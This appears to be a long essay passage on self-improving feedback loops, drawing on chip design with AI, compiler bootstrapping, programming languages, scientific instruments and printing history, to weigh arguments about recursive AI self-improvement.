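In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam used Intel to argue that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. Vinding quotes the argument at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam regards an organization of people and computers as a kind of superhuman intelligence, since it can do things no individual can. Intel's teams use computers to design chips, the chips make the computers more powerful, and the computers run better simulations and take over more of the design work. Intel was therefore already a self-improving superintelligence, in Naam's sense, but its growth was slowing. He attributes the slowdown to other forces that tend to hold back growth as a system gets larger.

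Moore's law is better evidence for Naam's point than a company's growth, because a large firm can run out of new customers while its products improve as fast as ever. Chip density grew at a steady rate for more than forty years, even though each generation of chips gave designers better computers.

The usual reply is that the Intel engineers who worked on the Pentium had much faster computers than the designers of the 4004 but were no smarter. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote in 2012 that when a machine intelligence improves itself, by contrast, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving". If engineers' own thinking takes up half the time on a project, infinitely fast computers can at most double the project's speed. An AI that could also do the thinking would remove that limit.

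Vinding doubts that human engineers are the main bottleneck, because even a million times as many minds working on software would soon be waiting for hardware and energy, which depend on the whole economy. Intel's history gives some support to both sides. The shortage of engineers shaped how the company designed the 486, but no number of brilliant designers could have printed a modern chip without ASML's machines. Naam thinks machines smarter than people are possible, but told Gizmodo that they are much harder to build and further away than enthusiasts believe.

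### AI as a chip designer

AI has since begun to do some of the engineers' work. In 2021 a team at Google published a method in *Nature* for arranging the large blocks of a chip. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the program was trained on earlier chips before being used on a new one. The team reported that it produced layouts within six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts. Google used the method on its own AI chips.

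Other researchers disputed the comparison. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from what Google had released and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing, the technique Intel had used on the 386, often did better than Google's method. Google's team replied that the critics had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used too little computing power. Automatic placement was already decades old, so the dispute was about whether AI did it better than older software.

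Later systems changed the circuits themselves. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests code, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimized. Google planned to use the simpler circuit in an upcoming AI chip.

The best-documented case of 2026 is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project had taken nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. It said its AI models had sped up parts of the work, and also credited close cooperation between its software and hardware engineers and the experience of its partner Broadcom. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, takes the short timeline as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design.

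OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes the AI's role in more detail. The AI explored possible designs, shortened the cycle of measuring and checking them, and improved the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted on the chip. In tests on three AI models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated chip power as the Nvidia systems OpenAI chose for comparison. AI also helped to program the finished chip, and for some parts of one model its code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

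These sources don't give a precise figure for the share of the design cycle that AI now handles. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says that AI is cutting the usual cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year, which would save about half the time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a smaller effect in an interview that *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) summarizes. He said that engineers gave the AI components they had already optimized, and that it made them considerably smaller and took weeks off the schedule. If that means four weeks, AI shortened the design of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip by about a tenth, and the rest of the difference from a typical project would have other causes.

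The main suppliers of chip-design software now sell AI agents too. Synopsys planned to release a set of seven specialized agents generally by the end of 2026 (Downing 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*), and Cadence and Siemens offer similar products. A survey of all three companies, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing 2026), found that they mean different things by "autonomous" and that all their agents rely on older tools to check their work. Those tools, which descend from programs of the 1970s and 1980s, are still used to determine whether a design works.

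Jalapeño runs finished AI models and is not meant for training new ones, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out. The chip can still contribute to AI research by running AI systems that do some of it. But faster design shortens only part of the development cycle. OpenAI had working samples by June 2026 and planned to start using the chip in its data centres at the end of the year, so testing, production and installation would take at least another six months. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design and another nine to make, test and install. Halving the design time would shorten the cycle from 27 months to 18, and even if an AI could finish the design instantly, the cycle would still take nine months.

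## Compilers and software tools that build themselves

Chip designers depend on software, and programmers use software to write more software. Programmers' most important tool is the compiler. A processor can carry out only simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory or adding two numbers. Programmers instead write source code, such as "total = price × quantity". A compiler translates this line into instructions that fetch the two numbers, multiply them and store the result. A compiler written in the language it translates can also translate its own source code.

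### How a compiler comes to compile itself

The first compiler for a new language has to start from another language, because nothing can yet translate the new one. Suppose a team has designed a language and wants to write its compiler in that language. It can proceed like this:

1. The team writes a simple compiler in an existing language, such as C. This compiler handles only the basic features of the new language.
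2. Using only those basic features, the team writes another compiler in the new language.
3. It translates the new compiler with the simple one, which produces a working program.
4. It runs that program on its own source code. The team no longer needs the version in C.

A self-hosting compiler can build itself from its own source code, and programmers call the process of reaching that point bootstrapping. Its developers can then extend the language a little at a time. They write the code for a new feature using the old features, compile it, and can then use the new feature in the compiler's own source code. This is a feedback loop, because each version of the language makes the next somewhat easier to write, but people still have to think of every feature and write the code for it.

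### The three stages of GCC

GCC is a free compiler that programmers have used since the 1980s. Its standard build, which GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes, compiles GCC's source code three times. The computer's existing compiler translates this code into the stage 1 compiler, stage 1 translates the same code into stage 2, and stage 2 translates it into stage 3.

If the existing compiler produces slow programs, stage 1 will run slowly, because the existing compiler produced it. But stage 1 translates according to GCC's rules, so the programs it produces, including stage 2, are as fast as GCC can make them. Stage 2 follows the same rules as stage 1 but runs faster. When stage 2 translates the same source code, the result should be identical to stage 2 itself.

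The build compares stages 2 and 3, which should be identical, and any difference points to a bug. Mathematicians call such a result a fixed point, since repeating the process changes nothing. GCC therefore gains speed only once from compiling itself, between stages 1 and 2. Somebody has to change the source code to get a compiler that produces better programs.

Yudkowsky's hypothetical compiler could improve itself slightly more than an ordinary one because running faster let it search for more improvements. An ordinary compiler applies a fixed list of techniques and stops, so running faster only makes it finish sooner.

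Compilers can also pass on faults, much as a lathe passes on the errors in its lead screw. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler with hidden code that planted a backdoor in another program. Whenever this compiler compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it inserted the hidden code into the new compiler. GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3 would not reveal such a fault, because both would contain it.

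### What FORTRAN saved

A more convenient language can speed up programming far more than a faster compiler can. In the early 1950s most programmers wrote in assembly language, which gives machine instructions short names but still needs about one line per instruction. John Backus of IBM proposed an alternative, FORTRAN, in late 1953. Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that programming and debugging made up as much as three quarters of the cost of operating a computer, and that this share was bound to rise as computers became cheaper.

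*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who wrote a job in four hours as 47 FORTRAN statements. The computer translated them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The output was wrong, so he corrected the faulty statement and recompiled the program, which then worked. He thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

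Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, estimated the overall saving in programming and debugging costs at about four to one. By then, FORTRAN was thought to produce more than half of the new instructions at about sixty sites with IBM's 704 computer. Ryckman, who worked at an early FORTRAN site, reported that programming and coding effort fell by a factor of 5 to 10, but that total cost, including computer time, fell by a factor of only 2.5. Neither figure counts the time people spent formulating and analysing the problem, which FORTRAN did little to shorten.

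A bottleneck would produce this gap between the two factors. If programming and debugging take three quarters of a computer centre's budget, cutting their cost to a quarter of what it was reduces the total by a factor of 2.3. Cutting it to nothing would reduce the total by a factor of 4, because the computer still costs as much as before.

### Brooks on essential and accidental difficulty

Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, applied this reasoning to programming as a whole. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he divides the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties lie in working out exactly what a program should do and how its many parts should fit together. Accidental difficulties come from expressing that design in a particular language and running it on a particular machine.

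Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had all removed accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, gave programmers results while they still remembered what they were working on. But people cannot notice a delay of less than about a tenth of a second, so the gain from faster responses had a limit.

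If a share *a* of the work is accidental, a tool that removes all of it multiplies productivity by 1 / (1 − a). A tenfold gain therefore requires at least nine tenths of the work to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that it still was. The fivefold gain from high-level languages implies that at least 80% of the work had been accidental before them. A program that took 100 hours in assembly language would then take 20. If 10 of those 20 hours are still accidental, a tool that removes all the accidental work can only halve the time.

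Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years, though he thought steady work on many innovations could. He doubted that artificial intelligence would be the exception, because "the hard thing about building software is deciding what one wants to say". He had in mind speech recognition and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. His argument is strong against tools that only help programmers express a design, but much weaker against tools that can produce the design. Many people expect the AI systems that now write much of the code at AI companies to do this.

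### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated how quickly compilers had been making programs faster. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, explains the method, which compares a program's speed when compiled with and without the compiler's optimizations. Proebsting assumed that the optimized program would run about four times as fast and that compiler research had taken about 36 years. A fourfold speedup is two doublings, so on these assumptions compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, while Moore's law is often stated as a doubling of computing power about every 18 months.

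Scott tested the estimate on standard collections of programs, one of which included GCC. The last two columns below spread each gain evenly over the 45 years from 1955, the year Scott gives for the start of the research.

| Programs | Gain from optimization | Gain a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary programs, average | 3.3 times | 2.7% | 26 years |
| GCC, one of the eight | 2.8 times | 2.3% | 30 years |
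| Nine scientific programs, average | 8.1 times | 4.8% | 15 years |

Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time. The measured gains from compilers are probably somewhat too low, since the compiler Scott used made some improvements even with its optimizations turned off. Still, the figure for GCC, a less than threefold gain in speed over 45 years, is about as direct a measure as possible of how much compilers have sped up compilers.

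A later, more casual test found even slower progress. *On Proebsting's Law* (zeux, 2022) compared the 2010 and 2020 versions of LLVM, another widely used compiler. On most tasks, the newer version produced programs that ran 10 to 15% faster, a rate that would double program speed about every 50 years. The test used a single graphics library that its programmer had already tuned by hand, so there was less left for a compiler to improve.

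The newer LLVM also took more than twice as long to produce an optimized program, 1.35 seconds instead of 0.62. Compilers mostly improve by looking for more ways to speed up a program, and the search takes time. Compiling the compiler with itself gains 10 to 15%, which is much smaller than this slowdown. In this respect the newer compiler was a slightly worse tool for building its successor. Builds without optimization, which programmers often use for testing, took only 13% longer.

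Proebsting suggested that researchers should perhaps work on making programmers more productive instead. Another computer scientist, Bill Pugh, replied that the two aims overlap. A convenient language is practical only if its compiler produces fast enough code, as FORTRAN's did.

### Engelbart's team

Engelbart's 1962 plan focused on the people who used computers. He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing "the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). He wanted people to develop their concepts, vocabulary, methods and equipment together, rather than accumulate clever tricks. Besides the tools it showed in 1968, his team helped develop networked computers and forerunners of the graphical user interface.

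Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he knew of nobody who had come closer than Engelbart to carrying out the plan of UberTool, an imaginary firm whose tools improve one another. Computer tools help one another more than most tools do, Engelbart understood this years before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team. Engelbart never said that his team would get far ahead of the rest of the world, but Hanson thought it should have had a good chance if mutual improvement could do that for a small group.

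In Overcoming Bias' *Friendly Teams*, Hanson observes that Engelbart's tools do not seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He doubts that a demonstration of modern software would have helped much, because the team would still have lacked a large community's experience. For example, according to a comment on Hanson's first post, Engelbart expected people to type on a small one-handed keyboard by pressing several keys at once, like a chord. The public adopted the mouse but not the keyboard. Hanson then asks why a small team of AI minds should be expected to succeed where UberTool would fail.

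Yudkowsky, in *Recursion, Magic* and a follow-up post, replied that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough", because the tools left their users' minds unchanged. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%. Most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a mouse doesn't help with. This is close to Brooks's distinction, with the typewriter as the accidental difficulty. Yudkowsky says the outcome might have been very different if each click of the mouse had raised the user's IQ by a point.

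Yudkowsky also thought the team was too small a part of the computer industry, since the team bought its hardware and electricity and took most of its ideas from outside. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. He and Hanson largely agree on this point.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much computer tools had helped. Hanson found it hard to believe that modern tools make an office worker only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, even at creating better tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind's own design should count as recursive. Yudkowsky answered that only the gains people reinvest in better tools matter, and that most office work doesn't go into making better tools.

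The history of programming languages supports Hanson on the size of the gain. People use languages to write software tools, including new languages, and a fivefold improvement is far more than 10%. But the same history supports Yudkowsky on acceleration, because Brooks expected each later language to bring a smaller gain than the move away from assembly had. IBM also let others benefit from FORTRAN, so the language could not have put one team far ahead.

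### Chiang's argument from compilers

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against runaway AI in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a New Yorker essay from March 2021. A compiler can improve itself through bootstrapping, but the improvement soon stops, and Chiang sees no reason to expect AI to be different. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply by cowtrix on a personal blog, disputes several of the argument's premises.

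One premise is that being intelligent does not enable someone to create greater intelligence. Chiang asks whether a person with an IQ of 300 would know how to raise another such person's IQ to 350. cowtrix suggests taking smaller steps, since going from 300 to 301 sounds easier and could be repeated fifty times. That works only if the later steps are about as easy as the early ones. Yudkowsky's compiler also improves in repeated steps, but the gains soon shrink to almost nothing.

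Chiang also assumes that nobody can improve a mind without understanding how it works, because minds have no hidden "intelligence knobs" to turn. cowtrix replies that computation is such a knob for AI. Researchers have made AI systems far more capable by training them with more computation, without understanding the resulting networks. This is a good answer to Chiang's premise, but computation depends on chip factories, electricity and money, so adding more of it is self-improvement only if the AI helps to supply them.

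Chiang also does not think speed would be enough. He compares running an AI as capable as an average programmer at a hundred times the speed for a year to locking a person in a room for a century with one programming task. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) similarly argues that chimpanzees would never create a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it.

The comparison with compilers assumes that an AI working on its own code would be doing the same kind of job, and that assumption faces a strong objection. A compiler must preserve what a program does, so GCC has succeeded when stages 2 and 3 of its build are identical. A learning system can search for a new design by trying a change, measuring the result and keeping whatever works better, as AlphaEvolve did with Google's arithmetic circuit. It has no built-in reason to stop changing after one round.

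A search can still run out of discoveries. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked the abstract understanding that guides people to promising ideas. Lenat concluded that it knew too little about the world, an explanation Hanson finds plausible. On either account, a system that knew and understood more could have kept improving for longer, though neither implies how much longer.

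Chiang also argues that intelligence can be only so general, whereas an explosion would need it to have no limit. cowtrix accepts that there may be a limit but sees no reason for it to be near the human level. It could be several orders of magnitude higher, which would leave room for a great deal of improvement.

Finally, Chiang argues that recursive self-improvement does happen, but to human civilization as a whole, not to individuals. De Vries mostly agrees in *Until Its Time Comes*, a response to the essay. Hall had reached a similar view in 2007 but drew a different conclusion. Single programs such as Eurisko had always stopped improving, but the scientific community had not, because its members could abandon one another's mistaken assumptions. Hall reasoned that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He thought the machines'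 self-improvement could continue without limit only once there were many of them, each as able as a research scientist. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined.

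## Scientific instruments that improve through the science they make possible

Scientists use instruments to study nature, and what they learn sometimes helps them build better instruments. This feedback loop is less direct than a compiler's, because somebody has to discover something useful first. It is also unclear how the loop could start, since the makers of the first thermometers had no better thermometer to check theirs against, and so no obvious way to tell a good one from a bad one.

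In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that workmen marked thermometers by their own private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another", as quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, course notes on a book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. To agree on a scale, thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried snow and a candle flame, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. But nobody could check that butter always melts at the same temperature without a thermometer they already trusted.

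The space between the fixed points caused a similar problem. A thermometer shows the height of a liquid, so its maker has to assume a rule that turns height into temperature, and testing the rule would require knowing the true temperature. If makers divided the space between freezing and boiling into equal steps, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one filled with alcohol read 44°C and one filled with water read 26°C.

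### Starting from an imperfect standard

Chang's answer is that a rough standard was enough to start with. People used it to make a better one, then used the better one to correct the first. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which knowledge grows in stages, each building on the one before and improving on it in some way, such as accuracy or range.

The first standard for temperature was the sense of touch. People trusted a thermoscope, a tube of fluid without a numbered scale, because the fluid rose when things felt hotter. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope shows a single temperature. People sensibly believe the thermoscope, although their hands gave them their first reason to trust it. Chang compares this to scratched glasses that still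 let the wearer see the scratches.

Thermoscopes then helped people choose fixed points, which also needed correcting. The Geneva scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of water, which then did not boil until it reached 112°C. Henry Cavendish, who worked on the problem for the Royal Society in the 1770s, recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, because the steam's temperature varied much less. About a century later, John Aitken found that steam could also cool below its usual temperature without condensing if the air contained no dust. Ordinary water contains air and ordinary air contains dust, so the method had worked for reasons its users did not know.

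### From Regnault to Kelvin

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without relying on any theory of heat. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least give the same reading. Mercury thermometers failed this test. In Regnault's figures, reproduced in the NYU notes, two mercury thermometers made of different glass read 354.0°C and 360.5°C when an air thermometer read 350°C. But two thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C, even well above 300°C.

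Agreement among air thermometers was weaker evidence than agreement among Whitworth's three plates, because air thermometers could all give the same wrong reading if air expands unevenly. Regnault also found a gas whose thermometer readings differed from those of air by almost 3°C at 320°C.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. His *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) based one on Carnot's theory of heat engines and calculated it from Regnault's measurements of steam. In his revised definition of 1854, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. If such an engine takes in 373 units of heat at the boiling point of water and gives out 273 at the freezing point, the two temperatures are in the ratio 373 to 273.

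Nobody can build a perfect engine, but Thomson and James Joule worked out that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same temperature scale as one. To measure how far a real gas differs from an ideal one, they forced gas through a narrow opening and recorded how much it cooled, since an ideal gas would not cool at all. From this they calculated that an air thermometer reads about 0.4°C too low at 300°C.

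They had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the reasoning seems circular. Later physicists dealt with this by using the uncorrected scale to estimate the error, adjusting the scale, and then estimating the error again. The second adjustment is tiny, because an error of 0.4°C at 300°C is only 0.07% of the absolute temperature and changes the estimated correction by less than a thousandth of a degree. The loop therefore settles almost at once, as GCC's build does, and repeating the calculation cannot make up for poor measurements of the gas.

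### Particle accelerators

An accelerator uses electric fields to give charged particles more energy, so that physicists can study smaller structures and create heavier particles. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron in the early 1930s, plotted the energy of each new accelerator against the year it started. *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) quotes his 1962 conclusion that the record energy rose tenfold every six years. At that rate it doubled every 1.8 years, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip doubles.

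No single kind of accelerator kept up this pace. Sessler (1988), in *New Particle Acceleration Techniques*, points out that only the outline of all the techniques together is exponential. Panofsky and Breidenbach (1999), in *Accelerators and detectors*, describe how each technique worked and what held it back:

| Technique | Source of the energy | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Electrostatic machine | One very large voltage | Equipment could not hold a higher voltage; about 10 million electronvolts |
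| Cyclotron, 1932 | The same small voltage, crossed many times | Near the speed of light, particles fall out of step with the voltage |
| Betatron, 1940 | A changing magnetic field | Electrons radiate energy away; about 300 million electronvolts |
| Synchrotron, from the 1940s | Repeated pushes around a ring | The size, strength and cost of the magnets |

Physicists overcame the cyclotron's limit with phase stability, which Vladimir Veksler and Edwin McMillan discovered independently in the mid-1940s. If the voltage changes at the right moment, a particle that arrives early or late gets a push that brings it back into step. In the early 1950s, physicists found that alternating magnets could squeeze a beam much more tightly, so a ring could use smaller magnets. Later they made stronger magnets from superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance.

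They also began to collide two beams head on. When a beam hits a stationary target, most of its energy carries the debris forward, and the useful energy grows only with the square root of the beam's energy. A tenfold rise in beam energy every six years therefore raised the useful energy only about threefold. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was designed for two beams of 7 trillion electronvolts. A single beam would need about 100,000 trillion electronvolts to produce equally energetic collisions with a stationary target.

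Later versions of Livingston's plot count colliders at this higher, equivalent energy. By that measure, Panofsky and Breidenbach estimate that the cost per unit of energy fell about 10,000-fold. *Particle accelerators* (Rossi, 2019) describes the first cyclotrons as hand-sized. Energy rose even more between those machines and the LHC, at least ten-billion-fold, so on these figures the leading machine became roughly a million times more expensive.

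Discoveries made with accelerators seem to have contributed little to the design of later ones. Phase stability and tighter focusing came from studying how beams move, and the other advances came from radio engineering and materials science. None depended on a particle discovered with an earlier accelerator. Builders did learn from each machine, though, and the discoveries made with it helped persuade governments to pay for another.

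### DNA sequencing

Biology supplied more of the tools for its own instruments. Sequencing DNA means finding the order of its chemical units, or bases. A human genome has about three billion of them. Frederick Sanger's 1977 method used DNA polymerase, an enzyme that cells use to copy DNA. Arthur Kornberg had isolated the enzyme from bacteria in the 1950s. Many later machines used a process called PCR to copy each piece of DNA many times before reading it. PCR requires repeated heating, so it used a heat-resistant polymerase from a bacterium that biologists had found in a Yellowstone hot spring in the 1960s.

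Chemists are still improving this step. *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (2026), a blog post about an American maker of sequencing machines, describes a new copying method that works at a constant temperature. The method fits more DNA onto each wafer, the disc on which the machine reads the DNA, and removes the need for a large separate PCR instrument.

NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, estimates that the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. A cheaper, less complete version would have cost about $95 million in 2001, according to NHGRI data reported in DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, and $525 in 2022. The decline was far from steady:

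| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | $95 million | $14 million | 32% |
| 2006–2015 | $14 million | $1,500 | 64% |
| 2015–2022 | $1,500 | $525 | 14% |

Progress was fastest in the middle period, which began when laboratories replaced Sanger's method with machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. The first genome also made later ones easier, because a computer can match short fragments to a known sequence instead of assembling them from scratch. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that a genome without such a reference would need more sequencing. The instrument's results clearly made the instrument more useful, but a laboratory gets most of that benefit only once.

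Sequencing costs may have begun another rapid fall. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome, which would mean that costs have fallen by about 42% a year since 2022. However, Ultima Genomics' *Germline genetics* bases the $60 figure on the list price of the wafers, while NHGRI's costs include staff, equipment and overheads. For comparison, Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade genomes to the public for $599 in August. Even NHGRI's figures exclude most of the work of interpreting the sequence, so cheaper sequencing does not reduce the total cost by the same proportion.

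### Whether instruments lead theory

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, argued that new instruments often come before the theories that explain what they reveal. His 1984 essay *Of Sealing Wax and String* uses the example of Galileo's telescope, which came from spectacle making and showed moons around Jupiter that no astronomer had predicted. In his view, experimenters' skill with apparatus drives much of science and technology. Panofsky and Breidenbach write that accelerators and detectors "largely paced" the understanding of particle physics. Regnault's thermometers also fit this pattern, since he compared them without first settling what heat was.

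The opposing view is that theory and demand determine which instruments people build. Thomson notes that the French government ordered Regnault's work because it wanted data for the theory of the steam engine. Thomson could not have devised his own temperature scale without Carnot's theory, and physicists worked out phase stability before they built accelerators that used it. Mokyr, borrowing Rosenberg's phrase, calls economic need a "focusing device". He adds that need does not guarantee a solution, and that technology also gives scientists problems to solve, such as why high-pressure steam engines waste less heat.

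Price's argument is more convincing about what scientists discover than about which instruments they get to build. The French government's interest in steam explains why it paid Regnault, but not why mercury thermometers gave different readings. If the next instrument also has to wait for a theory or a government willing to fund it, the feedback is weaker, because a better instrument by itself will speed up progress less.

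### The time and money each step took

Getting from a measurement to a new instrument depended on particular people and usually took years. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, Thomson went to Paris in 1845 to work in Regnault's laboratory and first read an account of Carnot's theory there. He proposed the absolute temperature scale three years later and took another six years to reach its later form. Physicists needed more than a decade to get from the first cyclotron to phase stability, and about two decades passed between Kornberg's enzyme and Sanger's method. A more precise thermometer or a faster sequencer could reduce the time spent measuring, but people still had to work out what the measurements meant.

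The next discovery also often cost more than the last. Panofsky and Breidenbach explain that the most interesting collisions become rarer with the square of the energy. An accelerator with ten times the energy therefore needs a hundred times the collision rate to collect data as quickly, and colliders' rates had not risen that fast. Sequencing is an exception in cost per genome, but cheap genomes also encourage larger studies. Ultima's machine can read up to 60,000 genomes a year, which would cost $3.6 million at $60 each.

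The LHC came close to its design energy in 2015, and the record has barely risen since. At Livingston's pace, the record would have risen almost 70-fold by 2026. Money is a large part of the reason for the slowdown. The US Congress cancelled a more powerful collider in 1993 (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). CERN now wants to build a successor to the LHC at a cost of about 16 billion euros, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), and still has to persuade governments to pay for it.

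## Writing, printing and science as aids to invention

A discovery improves later instruments only if it reaches the people who build them, and inventors have long relied on writing, printing and organized science for that. Sadi Carnot, for example, died when William Thomson was eight. Thomson could use Carnot's theory for the absolute temperature scale only because other people had preserved it and published an account of it.

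A meta-technology is a technology whose main use is to help people find, keep or pass on other technologies. A technology can be useful in many trades without being one. Steam engines pumped mines, drove mills and hauled trains, but did little to help anyone invent. One way to tell the difference is to imagine losing the technology. A mill stops the same day if it loses its engine, but can run for years without its books and drawings. Its owners may, however, find it harder to improve the machinery, or to replace a skill when the last person who has it dies.

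Writing and printing fit the definition loosely, because people have also used them for accounts, laws, letters and prayers. Science fits it better, though many scientists have had no interest in technology.

### What records do for inventors

The simplest benefit of writing is that it stores knowledge. A skill that exists only in people's memories disappears if one generation fails to learn it, but later generations can still consult a written description. Renaissance architects studied Roman building methods in a book Vitruvius wrote about 1,400 years earlier.

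Printing made copying more exact. Suppose each scribe copies a table of numbers from the previous scribe's copy and gets 1% of them wrong. After ten copies, nearly 10% of the numbers are wrong, and each chain of copies has its own errors. Printers also make mistakes, but the copies in a print run have mostly the same ones, so one list of corrections works for the whole run.

Cheaper copies also let one person compare several texts. In 1563 the young Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close to each other. One set of printed tables had the date wrong by about a month and another by several days, and Tycho decided that astronomy needed better observations. Readers could also send corrections. After Abraham Ortelius published an atlas in 1570, geographers around Europe sent him improvements, which he used in later editions.

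Finally, records give people access to ideas from outside their own trade and town. Many inventions combine existing ideas, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. Someone who knows 10 ideas can form 45 pairs, and someone who knows 20 can form 190. Most pairs are useless, but inventors can try a useful one only if they know both ideas.

### Writing

Clerks in the Mesopotamian city of Uruk were writing on clay tablets by about 3300 BC. Most of the early tablets record grain, beer, livestock and workers' rations, and most of the rest are lists of words for trainee scribes to copy. The oldest known literature dates from about 700 years later, and collections of worked mathematical problems appeared more than a thousand years after the first accounts. The best-known Mesopotamian instructions for making glass come from a royal library of the seventh century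 BC, about 900 years after craftsmen began making glass vessels.

Writing was therefore available to inventors long before it helped them much. Few people could read, and those who could were mostly clerks and priests, not potters or smiths. Craftsmen taught by showing, and much of what they knew was hard to put into words. The word lists are an early case of writing helping to spread writing, because they helped train more clerks, but they did not change what the clerks wrote about.

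### Books and their prices

*Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many books western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. Output grew by about 1% a year on average, doubling about every 70 years. The figures for the Middle Ages are estimates of the number of individual manuscripts, while those for later centuries start from the number of printed titles or editions (Our World in Data, *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*). Buringh and van Zanden consider their results conservative.

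Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century, according to a passage that Our World in Data quotes. Annual output had therefore risen at least a hundredfold in about 200 years, or at least 2.3% a year. The press was not the only cause. Buringh and van Zanden credit the increase after 1450 to lower prices and probably also to higher literacy. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, factors other than innovation explain most of the variation before printing.

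Prices show more clearly how the technology itself improved. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports an estimate from Dutch data that the real price of books fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500, or 2.2% a year. Over the next three centuries it only halved, falling about 0.2% a year. Printers made far more books after 1500 than before, but their methods hardly changed.

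### Printing and the growth of cities

Economists had found no sign of printing's effects in national figures for productivity or income. Dittmar looked for them in individual cities instead, using population as a sign of prosperity because few records of city incomes exist. By 1500, 205 of the 1,811 cities in the data had a press. Overall, Dittmar found that these cities grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one.

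In a comparison of 495 cities, those with early presses grew no faster than the others between 1400 and 1500, after adjustment for differences such as size, location and universities. But by 1600, a city with an early press was about 21% larger (0.19 on a logarithmic scale) than an otherwise similar city that had been the same size in 1500.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, Germany, where Johannes Gutenberg developed the press around 1450. Casting metal type required an alloy of lead, tin and antimony whose recipe was a trade secret. Gutenberg's former apprentices and the people they trained carried the recipe outwards, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early. Distance from Mainz had no significant connection with growth before printing. If it affected later growth only through the press,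 the extra growth of nearby cities can be attributed to printing.

This method gives a larger advantage, 0.58 on the same scale, which would make a city with a press 79% larger after a century. But the margin of error runs from about 1% larger to about three times as large, so the result is much better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is. Repeating the test with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead of Mainz gave no significant result.

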